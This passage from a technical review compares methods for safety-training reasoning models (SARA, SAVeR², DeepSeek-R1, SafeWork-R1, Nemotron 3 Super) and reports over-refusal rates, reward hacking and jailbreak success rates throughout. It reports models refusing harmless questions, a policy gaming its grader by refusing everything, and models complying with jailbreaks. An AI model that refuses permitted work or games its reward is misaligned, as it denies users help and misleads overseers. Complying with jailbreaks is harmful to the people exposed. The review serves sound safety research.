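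Zhou and colleagues compared SARA with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the safety of the final answer on harmful prompts. They trained both on the same 2,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful SafeChain prompts and the percentage of prompts answered in two over-refusal tests.

| Model | Training | Safe answers | Answered, OR-Bench (hard part) | Answered, XSTest |
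|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 79.80 | 67.55 | 66.45 |
| | RECAP | 98.80 | 67.02 | 76.00 |
| | SARA | 95.40 | 91.21 | 88.00 |
| 14 billion parameters | None | 64.00 | 97.80 | 92.67 |
| | RECAP | 96.60 | 99.62 | 93.00 |
| | SARA | 95.00 | 96.82 | 93.78 |

With the same prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 67% of the OR-Bench questions after RECAP and 91% after SARA. The larger model rarely refused harmless questions before this training, and it was about equally willing to answer after either method. But when Zhou and colleagues used the 2,000 prompts for *SAFEPATH*'s supervised method, the larger model's OR-Bench score fell to 66.11%. Training on 50% harmful prompts can evidently lead to very different amounts of over-refusal, depending on the training method and the starting model.

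Zhou and colleagues never varied the number of benign prompts, so SARA doesn't supply the comparison missing from Qwen's experiment. They tested the parts of the harmful-prompt reward separately but reported only safety results for those runs, so it's unclear which part made the smaller model more willing to answer harmless questions.

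## SAVeR²: harmful, harmless and reasoning prompts selected by difficulty

TARS and SARA mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones but had no separate block of mathematics or code. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) put harmful prompts, benign-sensitive prompts and reasoning tasks into the same updates, and chose the harmful prompts and reasoning tasks by their difficulty for the model. In their main experiments, they trained DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and three models distilled from it (1.5, 7 and 14 billion) this way. A smaller test used Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

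### What went into the mixture

| Part | Sources |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | JailBreakHub, ALERT, WildGuardMix |
| Benign-sensitive prompts | FalseReject |
| Reasoning tasks | Polaris (mathematics), Open-R1 (code), WebInstruct (many subjects) |

The training sets had 1,000 prompts for the smallest model, then 2,000, 3,000 and 15,000. Sun and colleagues don't report how many prompts came from each part in the main text or the appendices, so both the safety share and the harmful fraction are unknown.

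The nearest published figures come from *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares many researchers and the same three sources of harmful prompts with SAVeR². It used 400 harmful and 220 benign prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 340 harmful and 170 benign prompts for a 14-billion-parameter one. About two thirds of the prompts were therefore harmful, but the reinforcement learning included no reasoning tasks, and SAVeR² may have used a different balance.

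SAVeR² trained the three smaller models with a batch size of 48, four rollouts per prompt and up to 160 steps. The largest model had a batch size of 128 and 500 steps. If the 48 counts rollouts, each step had 12 prompts, and 160 steps make about one pass through the 2,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model. A part that made up 10% of the set would then supply only about one prompt per step. If the 48 counts prompts, 160 steps make nearly four passes.

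Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on responses to 100 harmful prompts. Each response assessed the request, refused it and offered a safe alternative. In the smallest model, this warm-up raised the training reward from 0.42 to 0.75 at step 20 and from 0.72 to 0.89 at step 100. The published settings are puzzling because one pass through 100 examples with a batch size of 128 is a single update, which should barely change a model at the stated learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

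### Scoring the prompts

A response to a harmful prompt gets four scores between 0 and 1, for whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer gives useful, safe advice. GPT-4o assigns these scores using guidelines that another language model wrote for each prompt. Mathematics and code get the usual automatic checks, and a model grades the other reasoning tasks.

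GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 90% to 94% of responses, depending on the score. A different model, Llama Guard, judged most of the final safety tests, so the trained models are less likely to have done well only by exploiting GPT-4o's mistakes.

The same scores decide which prompts enter training:

1. The warmed-up model writes several responses to every prompt in the harmful and reasoning pools, and the graders score them.
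2. The difficulty of prompt $i$ is $d_i = 1 - \bar{R}_i$, where $\bar{R}_i$ is its mean reward.
3. The rule drops the easiest 10% of each pool.
4. It samples from the rest without replacement, giving each prompt the weight

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(d_i - d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

By default, the target difficulty $d^*$ and the width $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of difficulty among the prompts left in that pool. Sun and colleagues do not describe any such selection for the benign-sensitive prompts.

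The four safety scores can add up to 4, which would make some difficulties negative. Dividing the total by four avoids this and leaves the weights unchanged, because it shrinks $d_i - d^*$ and $s$ by the same factor. The examples below use this 0-to-1 scale.

Suppose the remaining harmful prompts have a mean difficulty of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Harmful prompt | Mean reward | Difficulty | Weight |
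|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly handled well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Handled unevenly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Fails on every score | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.011 |

On any one draw, the rule is about 90 times less likely to pick the third prompt than the second, but it never excludes the third. By contrast, Liu and colleagues discard every prompt with a difficulty of exactly 0 or 1, which removes the prompts the model always fails as well as those it has mastered.

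A prompt that the model always answers harmfully may get more weight than the table shows. If the model decides in its reasoning to help and then does so, its reasoning and answer agree, so the response could earn the full consistency score. If it scores 1 for consistency and 0 for everything else, the mean reward is 0.25, the difficulty is 0.75 and the weight rises to 0.22.

Such a prompt can also produce a gradient, since a harmful response may score higher than the others if its reasoning at least identifies the danger. The update would then reinforce the harmful answer along with the reasoning, as with other graded rewards.

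### Weak points in the selection rule

Sun and colleagues' default width is too broad to produce the sharp peak around the target difficulty that they describe. If the difficulties in a pool follow a bell curve and the rule selects only a small part of the pool, the selected prompts still have about 71% ($1/\sqrt{2}$) of the pool's spread in difficulty.

The rule has even less effect when the pool has two clusters. If half the prompts have a difficulty of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Both clusters get a weight of 0.61, so the selection doesn't change their proportions, and no prompts are at the target. The difficulties of harmful prompts may well be clustered like this, since in Qwen's filtering, at most about a tenth of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts had both safe and unsafe responses. The graded scores in SAVeR² would give some prompts intermediate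 difficulties.

The 10% cut can also fail. If more than a tenth of the prompts have perfect mean scores, the 10th percentile of difficulty is 0. The rule removes only prompts below that threshold, so it would remove none.

A more basic problem is that mean reward doesn't measure disagreement between rollouts. A prompt whose four rollouts each score 0.5 has the same difficulty (0.5) as one whose rollouts score 0, 0, 1 and 1, but the first gives no gradient and the second gives a strong one. A developer who already has these scores could use their standard deviation to select prompts instead.

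Hard prompts need a separate check, since some are hard only because the label or the grader is wrong. For reasoning tasks, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) measures difficulty with a weak model and a strong one. It drops tasks that the weak model solves in at least 15 of 16 attempts. In science, where grading is less reliable, it also requires the strong model's success rate to exceed the weak model's by at least 0.5. A safety version could test a safer model on each harmful prompt that the policy always fails, keep the prompt if that model handles it well, and send it for human review if that model fails too.

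SAVeR² measures difficulty once, before training, but difficulty also changes during training. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) tested a two-stage filter on mathematics problems, in which the first stage selected problems using past results. Most of the problems that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, which suggests that past results are a poor guide to what a model still has to learn. This may be less of a problem in a run as short as SAVeR²'s.

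The evidence that the selection helps is a pair of training curves, in which the total reward converged with the selected prompts but never with randomly chosen ones. Sun and colleagues don't state the model size for this test or give benchmark scores for the random run, so it isn't clear how much less safe or capable that model was. They also replaced the whole selection rule with random choice, so the gain could have come from the 10% cut, the Gaussian weights or both. Kim and colleagues trained TARS without scoring prompts for difficulty in this way, so convergence evidently doesn't always require such scoring.

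### Protecting reasoning with gradient projection

Mixing in reasoning tasks lets the model keep practising them, but safety prompts can still push the same weights in the opposite direction. SAVeR² therefore compares two gradients, $g_s$ from the safety loss and $g_r$ from the reasoning loss. If their dot product is negative, a small step that lowers the safety loss will tend to raise the reasoning loss. SAVeR² removes the part of the safety gradient that causes this:

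$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the correction removes the component of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient, leaving $(0, 0.8)$. If $g_s$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the two gradients would not conflict, so $g_s$ would not be changed.

Doubling $g_r$ leaves $\tilde{g}_s$ unchanged, so the strength of this protection doesn't depend directly on how many reasoning tasks the batch contains. This makes it different from raising their share. But a small sample of reasoning tasks gives a noisier estimate of the direction to protect.

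The formula gives safety lower priority when the two conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it in reverse, removing the part of a user's fine-tuning gradient that opposes safety. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also restricts the safety update, allowing only directions that should leave general capabilities unchanged.

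Sun and colleagues prove that their correction prevents harm to reasoning, but only to a first approximation, for small steps along the exact gradients. The proof covers the loss on the reasoning tasks used to compute the gradient. SAVeR² samples extra reasoning tasks and keeps those that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of the safety gradient. This selection could weaken the protection for reasoning.

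Suppose an algebra problem has gradient $(1, 0)$, a programming problem has gradient $(0, 1)$ and the safety gradient is $(0.5, -1)$. The safety update would harm programming. If the selection keeps only the algebra problem, the projection detects no conflict and leaves that update unchanged. Sun and colleagues didn't test for this, but their selection is most likely to leave out the tasks that most need protection.

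It's also unclear whether the model is trained to reason. The paper's equations combine the corrected safety gradient with the reasoning gradient in the update, but its pseudocode uses only the corrected safety gradient. Under the pseudocode, the reasoning tasks would constrain safety training without training the model to reason.

### Removing the reasoning tasks

The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues don't state the model size for their ablation, but its scores match their main results for that model. The BSA (Beyond Safe Answer) benchmark scores the safety of the reasoning as well as the answer. Higher is better in every column.

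| Version | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.16 | 53.20 | 31.69 | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| No reasoning tasks | 98.29 | 99.20 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| Reasoning tasks, no projection | 98.93 | 97.20 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| Full method | 99.57 | 98.40 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |

Without reasoning tasks, the model scored 90.60 instead of 93.06 on MATH-500 and 30.13 instead of 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But projection needs a reasoning gradient, so removing the tasks also disables projection. In the third row, which adds reasoning tasks without projection, the MATH-500 score stayed at 90.60 and the LiveCodeBench score was 2.4 points higher than without the tasks. Taken at face value, these results mean that the whole gain in mathematics came from projection.

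These differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them. LiveCodeBench had 166 problems, so the full method solved only six more than the version without reasoning tasks. When Liu and colleagues repeated one supervised run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, LiveCodeBench scores ranged from 29.52 to 35.54, while MATH-500 scores varied by only 1.2 points. The difference of about 2.5 points in mathematics is therefore somewhat more credible.

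Other ablations weaken even that result. Removing the reward for harmless content also gave 90.60 on MATH-500, and removing the consistency reward gave 30.13 on LiveCodeBench, although both runs presumably kept the reasoning tasks and the projection. The 93.06 figure must be an average or a misprint, because one attempt at each of 500 problems can only give a multiple of 0.2.

Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. But the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer LiveCodeBench problems after training than before. Plain GRPO with a single safety reward scored slightly higher on that test than the full method, at 34.94. The full method kept more of the original ability across five mathematics, code and knowledge benchmarks, averaging 64.82, compared with 61.75 for plain GRPO and 65.50 before training.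 The average rose slightly after training in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models.

The clearest difference in the table is on BSA, where the score fell from 78.01 to 61.92 without reasoning tasks. Practice at reasoning may help a model analyse harmful requests, or the projection may stop safety training from shortening its reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also don't say whether they replaced the reasoning tasks with more safety prompts or trained on a smaller set.

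For the 671-billion-parameter model, the BSA score rose from 47.11 to 78.40, while MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. There were no ablations at that size.

### Adding the benign-sensitive prompts

Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the FalseReject prompts. Before any safety training, the model wrongly refused an average of 4.67% of harmless test prompts.

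| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 42% | 10% |
| Over-refusal on OKTest | 36% | 18% |
| Over-refusal on FalseReject | 65% | 39% |
| Average over-refusal | 47.67% | 22.33% |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 98.40% | 95.60% |
| Safe on StrongReject | 99.57% | 96.49% |
| Average safety | 98.99% | 96.05% |

The added prompts cut over-refusal by more than half, but they also raised the rate of unsafe responses from about 1% to 4%. On StrongReject, which has 313 requests tested in three forms, that means roughly 33 failures instead of 4. A developer might accept this trade-off for a general assistant but not for a model with dangerous specialist knowledge.

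The improvement extended beyond prompts like those in training. Over-refusal fell by a larger proportion on XSTest and OKTest, which come from other sources, than on FalseReject's own test prompts.

The safety scores in the "without" column are identical to Sun and colleagues' main 7-billion-parameter results, so the model behind those results seems to have had no benign-sensitive training. It refused nearly half the harmless test prompts. Sun and colleagues give no mathematics or code scores for the version trained on all three parts, so their experiments don't show how well the complete mixture preserves reasoning.

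Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison. To write benign prompts, they found the words in a harmful request that most affected the model's refusal, then had GPT-4o use those words in a harmless request. They report results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, with and without an extra training term that makes refusals depend less on the chat format.

| Training | Over-refusal, harmful only | Over-refusal, benign added | Safety, harmful only | Safety, benign added |
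|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.33% | 28.67% | 99.91% | 98.40% |
| With the extra term | 70.00% | 31.00% | 99.27% | 97.07% |

In both cases, over-refusal fell sharply and safety fell by one or two points. The average score on mathematics, code and knowledge tests rose slightly when the benign prompts were added, from 63.85 to 65.09 with plain GRPO. This is somewhat reassuring about the score that SAVeR² does not report, but this training had no reasoning tasks for the benign prompts to displace.

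The training curves also show why a developer should track over-refusal separately from the reward. In a standard safety run, the reward was close to its maximum by about step 40, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100.

Neither paper tested a range of benign prompt counts. A developer can infer that including some is much better than including none, but not whether half as many might have worked as well, or whether doubling them might have further reduced over-refusal or made the model less safe.

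The reward may also have limited the improvement in SAVeR². The published grading prompt for benign-sensitive requests awards 0.2 points for each of five things:

- recognising the user's good intention
- separating the safe and risky parts of the request
- offering a safe, practical solution
- explaining why the model can't address the risky parts directly
- containing nothing harmful

These criteria suit a borderline prompt such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting, but they suit a wholly harmless question less well because it has no risky part to separate or explain. A direct answer to such a question might earn 0.6, while one with an unnecessary warning might earn 1. Liu and colleagues count a response as a false refusal if it includes unwarranted safety warnings. If Sun and colleagues used the same definition, their reward encouraged some responses that their test counted as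 false refusals.

### How SAVeR² compares with TARS

Sun and colleagues re-ran TARS and their other baselines. With 7-billion-parameter models, TARS averaged 73.04 on their safety tests and SAVeR² averaged 92.80. They don't report which harmful fraction they used for TARS, although Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes how safe the model becomes and how reluctant it is to answer. SAVeR² also uses different rewards, prompts and warm-up data, so the comparison can't show that its mixture is better.

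Sun and colleagues leave TARS out of their over-refusal comparison. Liu and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 12.33% for TARS, well below SAVeR²'s 22.33%. The two papers appear to use the same TARS model, since its MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU scores are identical in both.

Sun and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of average safety and the percentage of harmless prompts answered. SAVeR² with benign-sensitive prompts scores 85.89, and the next-best model in their table scores 76.93. Applying the same formula to TARS gives about 84 with Liu and colleagues' safety scores and about 86 with Sun and colleagues' own. The two methods therefore score about the same, though SAVeR² is safer and TARS answers more harmless prompts.

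The gap between those two TARS figures comes mostly from WildJailbreak, where what appears to be the same model was safe on 70% of prompts in one paper and 78% in the other. The untrained model's scores also differ by 8 points. Both papers used 250 randomly selected prompts, so much of the difference may come from which prompts were selected.

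## DeepSeek-R1 and SafeWork-R1: safety prompts added late

TARS, SARA and SAVeR² used safety prompts from the first step of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek instead trained DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning first and added safety prompts near the end. Shanghai AI Laboratory followed a similar order in July 2025 with SafeWork-R1, which reasons about images as well as text. Neither developer reports a comparison with a run that spread the same safety prompts over every step, so their results don't establish whether adding them late is better.

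### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* and its supplement describe four stages of training:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for reasoning that stayed in one language.
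3. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 steps used only reasoning tasks, and the last 400 added general prompts, including the safety prompts.

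The third stage went back to the base model, so the first round of reinforcement learning shaped R1 only through the examples it supplied. R1's own weights therefore went through 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning without safety prompts. DeepSeek doesn't report how many of the 200,000 general examples contained refusals, so it isn't clear how often the model refused harmful requests when those steps began.

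### How much safety training fits into 400 steps

DeepSeek lists the prompts it had available for reinforcement learning:

| Type | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 |
| Code | 17,000 |
| Science (multiple choice) | 22,000 |
| Logic | 15,000 |
| General | 66,000 |

DeepSeek also mentions 12,000 questions on harmlessness and 8,000 bug-fixing problems, but doesn't make clear whether the table already counts them. Depending on what the table includes, safety prompts made up between 7.2% and 8.2% of the pool. DeepSeek doesn't report how many of the 12,000 were harmful and how many were sensitive but benign.

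DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on a separate dataset of 106,000 prompts, almost nine times the number of safety prompts it used for reinforcement learning.

Even the 12,000 figure probably overstates how much safety training R1 received. If the second stage kept the first stage's 32 questions per step, its last 400 steps used 12,800 prompts in total. DeepSeek doesn't report the mix of prompts in those steps. If it drew them in proportion to the pool, R1 trained on roughly 1,000 safety prompts, or two or three per step, which is about 2% of all the prompts in the 1,700 steps. Either the pool's 8% or the run's estimated 2% could reasonably be called the safety share, but a developer who confused them would train on a very different proportion of safety prompts.

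### The reason for waiting

DeepSeek limited the preference-based rewards to 400 steps to reduce reward hacking. It cites a training run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

DeepSeek shows no such curve for the safety reward model. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning. A policy could exploit the safety model by refusing everything, as Qwen's policy did when only a guard model graded it. A programming test might not reveal this, since Qwen's over-refusing model still did well on programming.

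The hacking argument also supports using few prompts graded by reward models more than it supports adding them late. If hacking depends on how many updates the policy takes against the reward model, spreading 1,000 safety prompts over 1,700 steps would expose the policy to the safety model about as much as packing them into the last 400 steps. Adding them late would be better only if hacking needs time to develop, for example because the policy gradually discovers an exploit and later updates reinforce it.

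The short final phase changed the model's behavior. Over the whole second stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 78.1 to 79.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek says the main gains were in instruction following and user preference, which the general prompts trained. It gives no safety scores for the model before this stage, so the effect of the safety prompts is unknown.

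### How safe R1 turned out to be

DeepSeek compared the finished model with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but wasn't trained as a reasoning model. The test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For the jailbreak version, DeepSeek combined the questions with templates from a collection of 2,232. In the table, "refusal" means a flat rejection, while an answer that engaged with the question and gave suitable warnings counted as safe.

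| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refusals, plain | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

R1 was somewhat less safe than V3 on plain questions and far less safe under jailbreaks. Users of DeepSeek's own service saw little of this difference because of the external filter, which checks conversations for risky keywords and sends the matches to V3 for review. The 85.9% figure applies to anyone who ran the open model without such a filter.

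We can't attribute the whole gap between R1 and V3 to the late start, because the models also differ in their fine-tuning data and in whether they write out long reasoning. On HarmBench, R1's safety score was 35.0 with its reasoning included in the evaluation and 58.0 without it, while V3 scored 67.0. Much of that gap therefore came from R1's reasoning, even though the safety reward covered the reasoning too. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

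The results show that this amount of late safety training was not enough to make R1 robust. The training may have used too few prompts, lacked jailbreaks, or come too late. DeepSeek describes the 12,000 prompts only as questions about harmlessness, so the first two explanations are at least as plausible as the timing.

### SafeWork-R1: general ability first, then everything together

Shanghai AI Laboratory built SafeWork-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions and refuse some requests. In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), it describes a longer sequence than DeepSeek's:

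| Stage | Training data | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Long worked reasoning, much of it from stronger models | None described |
| Reinforcement learning, part 1 | Knowledge and general reasoning tasks | No |
| Reinforcement learning, part 2 | Safety, human values and general tasks together | Yes |
| Efficiency training | General, safety and values tasks, with a push towards shorter reasoning on general tasks | Yes |
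| Search training | Questions that need outside sources, with rewards for accuracy and well-judged confidence | None described |

The laboratory gives two reasons for training general ability first. Its researchers observed that safety tends to degrade after further training on complex tasks, so they wanted to reinforce it afterwards. They also expected a more capable model to understand risky requests better. They publish no measurements to support either reason. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the last stage, which trains the model on complex search tasks and, as described, has no safety reward.

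SafeWork-R1 gives no prompt counts for reinforcement learning, so the share of safety prompts and the fraction of harmful prompts are both unknown. The published counts are for the graders' training data. The safety grader, for example, was trained on 45,000 image-and-text samples, material from public safety datasets, and 20,000 ordinary queries with both helpful and refusing answers. Annotators could label a response "unnecessary refusal", so the grader could learn to recognize over-refusal, which DeepSeek's safe-or-unsafe labels did not mark.

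The laboratory rewrote unsafe questions for the policy's own safety prompts by swapping synonyms, reordering words and restructuring sentences. This produced jailbreak-like prompts without the effort of searching for attacks that worked.

The laboratory's main reinforcement learning algorithm, CPGD, defines a rollout's advantage as the reward minus the mean and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Doubling the rewards on safety prompts would therefore double their advantages, so a developer using CPGD could give safety more influence without adding prompts. The laboratory didn't test this and kept the parts of its reward on comparable scales.

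SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2% on four safety benchmarks, up from 63.4% for its starting model. One of the four was the harmless part of XSTest, where the share of acceptable answers rose from 91.2% to 99.2%, so the model didn't become safer simply by refusing more. Its average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning also rose, from 61.2% to 68.9%.

Two of the results deserve more caution. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, a large loss that the laboratory calls "no significant drop". In tests of jailbreaks spread over several turns, the safe rate rose from 60.62% to 90.24%, but the laboratory judged the responses with the same safety grader that had supplied rewards during training. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the grader hadn't scored as very harmful.

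These gains came from the whole sequence, so they can't show that the order mattered. The laboratory compared models trained with and without the push towards shorter reasoning, but it reports no run that included safety training from the start.

### What happens to refusals in the meantime

Adding safety prompts late is safe only if the earlier reasoning training leaves refusals mostly intact, or if the late prompts can repair the damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* argues that training with automatically checked rewards improves reasoning without degrading safety. This claim depends on what the paper calls "plausible assumptions", so it isn't guaranteed to hold for every reasoning run.

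A small experiment from another setting supports the same conclusion for mathematics but not for general instructions. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that trains a model on test questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and rollouts that match it get a reward of 1. GRPO then updates the policy as usual.

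They trained five instruction-following models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics for 250 steps, then measured how often jailbreaks from three collections succeeded. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the attack success rate changed by 6 percentage points or less. In the other, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model tested on WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

They then added 50 harmless instructions from UltraFeedback, which Kim and colleagues also used for everyday prompts in TARS. The table shows how often attacks from the JailbreakV-28k collection succeeded before and after training.

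| Model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and 50 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% → 24% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% → 21% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% → 7% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5% → 4% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% → 1% | 1% → 3% |

All five models became easier to attack. Khattar and colleagues explain that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to comply in general, including with harmful requests. Training on mathematics presumably has no comparable effect, because it rewards a rollout for matching the most common final answer rather than for complying with an open-ended request.

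This explanation would reconcile the two papers. When neither includes harmful prompts, training on checkable problems can leave refusals unchanged while training on open-ended instructions weakens them. Leaving out safety prompts may weaken refusals mainly when the training includes general instructions.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, though. In their other mixtures, Khattar and colleagues set the number of added prompts at 60% of the mathematics set. If they did the same here, the 50 instructions joined about 83 mathematics problems and made up about 38% of the mixture. With eight prompts per step and 350 steps, each prompt would have come up about 21 times. The mathematics-only runs were also 100 steps shorter, so the comparison didn't control for training length.

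The reward is a bigger problem. On prompts without a numerical answer, the method used the last token of each response as its "answer", so the policy earned rewards for ending its responses the same way, regardless of their quality. A developer with a real helpfulness reward might see a smaller or larger rise in harmful compliance.

Small changes in the results may also be noise. The untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an attack success rate of 20% on WildJailbreak in one set of results and 6% in another. A rise from 1% to 3% therefore means little, but rises of 11 to 16 points in three models are harder to dismiss.

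The mathematics result may not extend to long runs either. R1 trained for 1,300 steps without safety prompts, five times as many as in these experiments, and it is a much larger model. Shanghai AI Laboratory observed that safety degrades after complex training. That observation may have come from longer or more varied runs, but without measurements it's hard to weigh against the other two papers.

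The KL penalty may not protect refusals during such a stretch, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in the first stage and kept most settings for the second. If refusals weakened during the first 400 steps, the weakened policy would become the new reference, and the penalty would then help keep refusals weak. Khattar and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the stable refusals in their mathematics runs didn't depend on one.

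### The strongest case for adding safety late

The best argument for adding safety prompts late combines three claims: reasoning training on checkable tasks does little harm to refusals, safety is quick to learn, and it is easy to lose. If all three hold, safety prompts early in the run are mostly wasted, because the policy soon refuses them every time and their groups use up rollouts without giving a gradient. Safety prompts at the end would correct whatever the reasoning training had changed, with little training left to undo the correction.

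There is some evidence that models learn safety quickly. In the safety run that Liu and colleagues plotted, the reward came close to its maximum by about step 40, so a developer with 1,700 steps wouldn't need to use all of them on prompts of that kind. R1's results suggest that harder jailbreaks could take much longer.

Mixing may also reduce reasoning ability. When Khattar and colleagues added jailbreak prompts to the mathematics, all 15 runs ended with mathematics scores 1.5 to 14 points lower than the corresponding runs without them, even though they had lengthened the mixed runs so that the models saw about as much mathematics. But the harmless instructions also lowered the scores of all five models, by 0.4 to 14.6 points, so the loss isn't specific to safety prompts. The crude reward may be the cause. When they gave no reward for responses without a numerical answer, the loss disappeared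 in the smallest Qwen model.

The main argument against adding safety prompts late is that the training then has to work quickly. If two or three safety prompts per step aren't enough, the developer must raise their share, which puts more pressure on a policy whose reasoning habits have already formed. Spreading the prompts throughout training also gives the developer an earlier warning, because a refusal rate that falls at step 300 shows up in the training rewards at that step, whereas a late schedule needs separate tests to catch it. Mixing all the tasks together also avoids having to decide when to switch. Nvidia did this with Nemotron 3 Super, which trained on safety and 20 other tasks together.

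The evidence suggests that a developer who delays safety prompts should still introduce them no later than the general instructions, although no experiment here tests this directly. DeepSeek did this by adding both kinds of prompt in the last 400 steps. Rewarding general helpfulness from step 1 and adding safety prompts only at the end would carry a risk that DeepSeek didn't take.

### A fair test of late addition

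A fair test would vary the timing of the safety prompts without changing their number. With 1,000 safety prompts, a run that adds them late would use 2.5 per step for the last 400 steps, and a run that spreads them evenly would use about 0.6 per step for all 1,700. Using 2.5 per step in both runs would be unfair because the second run would get more than four times as much safety training.

The general instructions need separate control because they may weaken refusals on their own. Four runs would cover the combinations:

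| General instructions | Safety prompts | What the run represents |
|---|---|---|
| Last 400 steps | Last 400 steps | DeepSeek's schedule |
| Last 400 steps | All 1,700 steps | Safety spread out |
| All 1,700 steps | Last 400 steps | Helpfulness trained without safety for 1,300 steps |
| All 1,700 steps | All 1,700 steps | Everything mixed from the start |

The first two runs test the timing of safety prompts in a schedule like DeepSeek's. If Khattar and colleagues' explanation is right, the third run should show the most damage. Comparing it with the fourth would show whether early safety prompts prevent that damage.

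All four runs should start from the same model and use the same prompts, reward models, number of reasoning tasks, learning rate and schedule for replacing the KL reference. A learning rate that shrinks during training would weaken the effect of the late safety prompts, which could be mistaken for an effect of order.

The number of useful safety groups can't be fixed in advance, because it depends on how often each policy refuses. The developer should match the safety prompts sampled across runs and report the number of useful groups as an outcome. A spread run might produce more useful groups, since reasoning updates between safety prompts could make the policy's responses to them mixed again. In a concentrated run, the policy might master the safety prompts within the first hundred steps.

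Testing at regular intervals would show whether refusals weakened during the reasoning-only stretch and whether the last 400 steps restored them. The tests should cover jailbreaks, over-refusal and reasoning, and use a judge that supplied none of the training rewards. The developer would also need to repeat each schedule several times to separate the effect of timing from chance, because Kim and Kumar found that quality can vary between runs of the same recipe.

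## Nemotron 3 Super: safety as one of 21 tasks trained together

Nvidia included safety prompts from the first step of reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, whereas DeepSeek added them late. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main training stage that mixes 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring answers. The environments cover mathematics, code, science, chat, instruction following, long documents, puzzles, tool use and safety.

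Nvidia says that training on all the environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single one led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. It gives no scores for the single-environment runs and doesn't name the benchmarks where performance fell.

### What Nvidia reports about the safety prompts

Two of the 21 environments concern safety. One aims to reduce over-refusal on safety-related prompts, and the other to make the model resist jailbreaks. Nvidia made the jailbreaks by rewording prompts from its supervised training data with a method modelled on the PAIR attack. It kept the rewordings that often succeeded against an early checkpoint that had only had supervised training.

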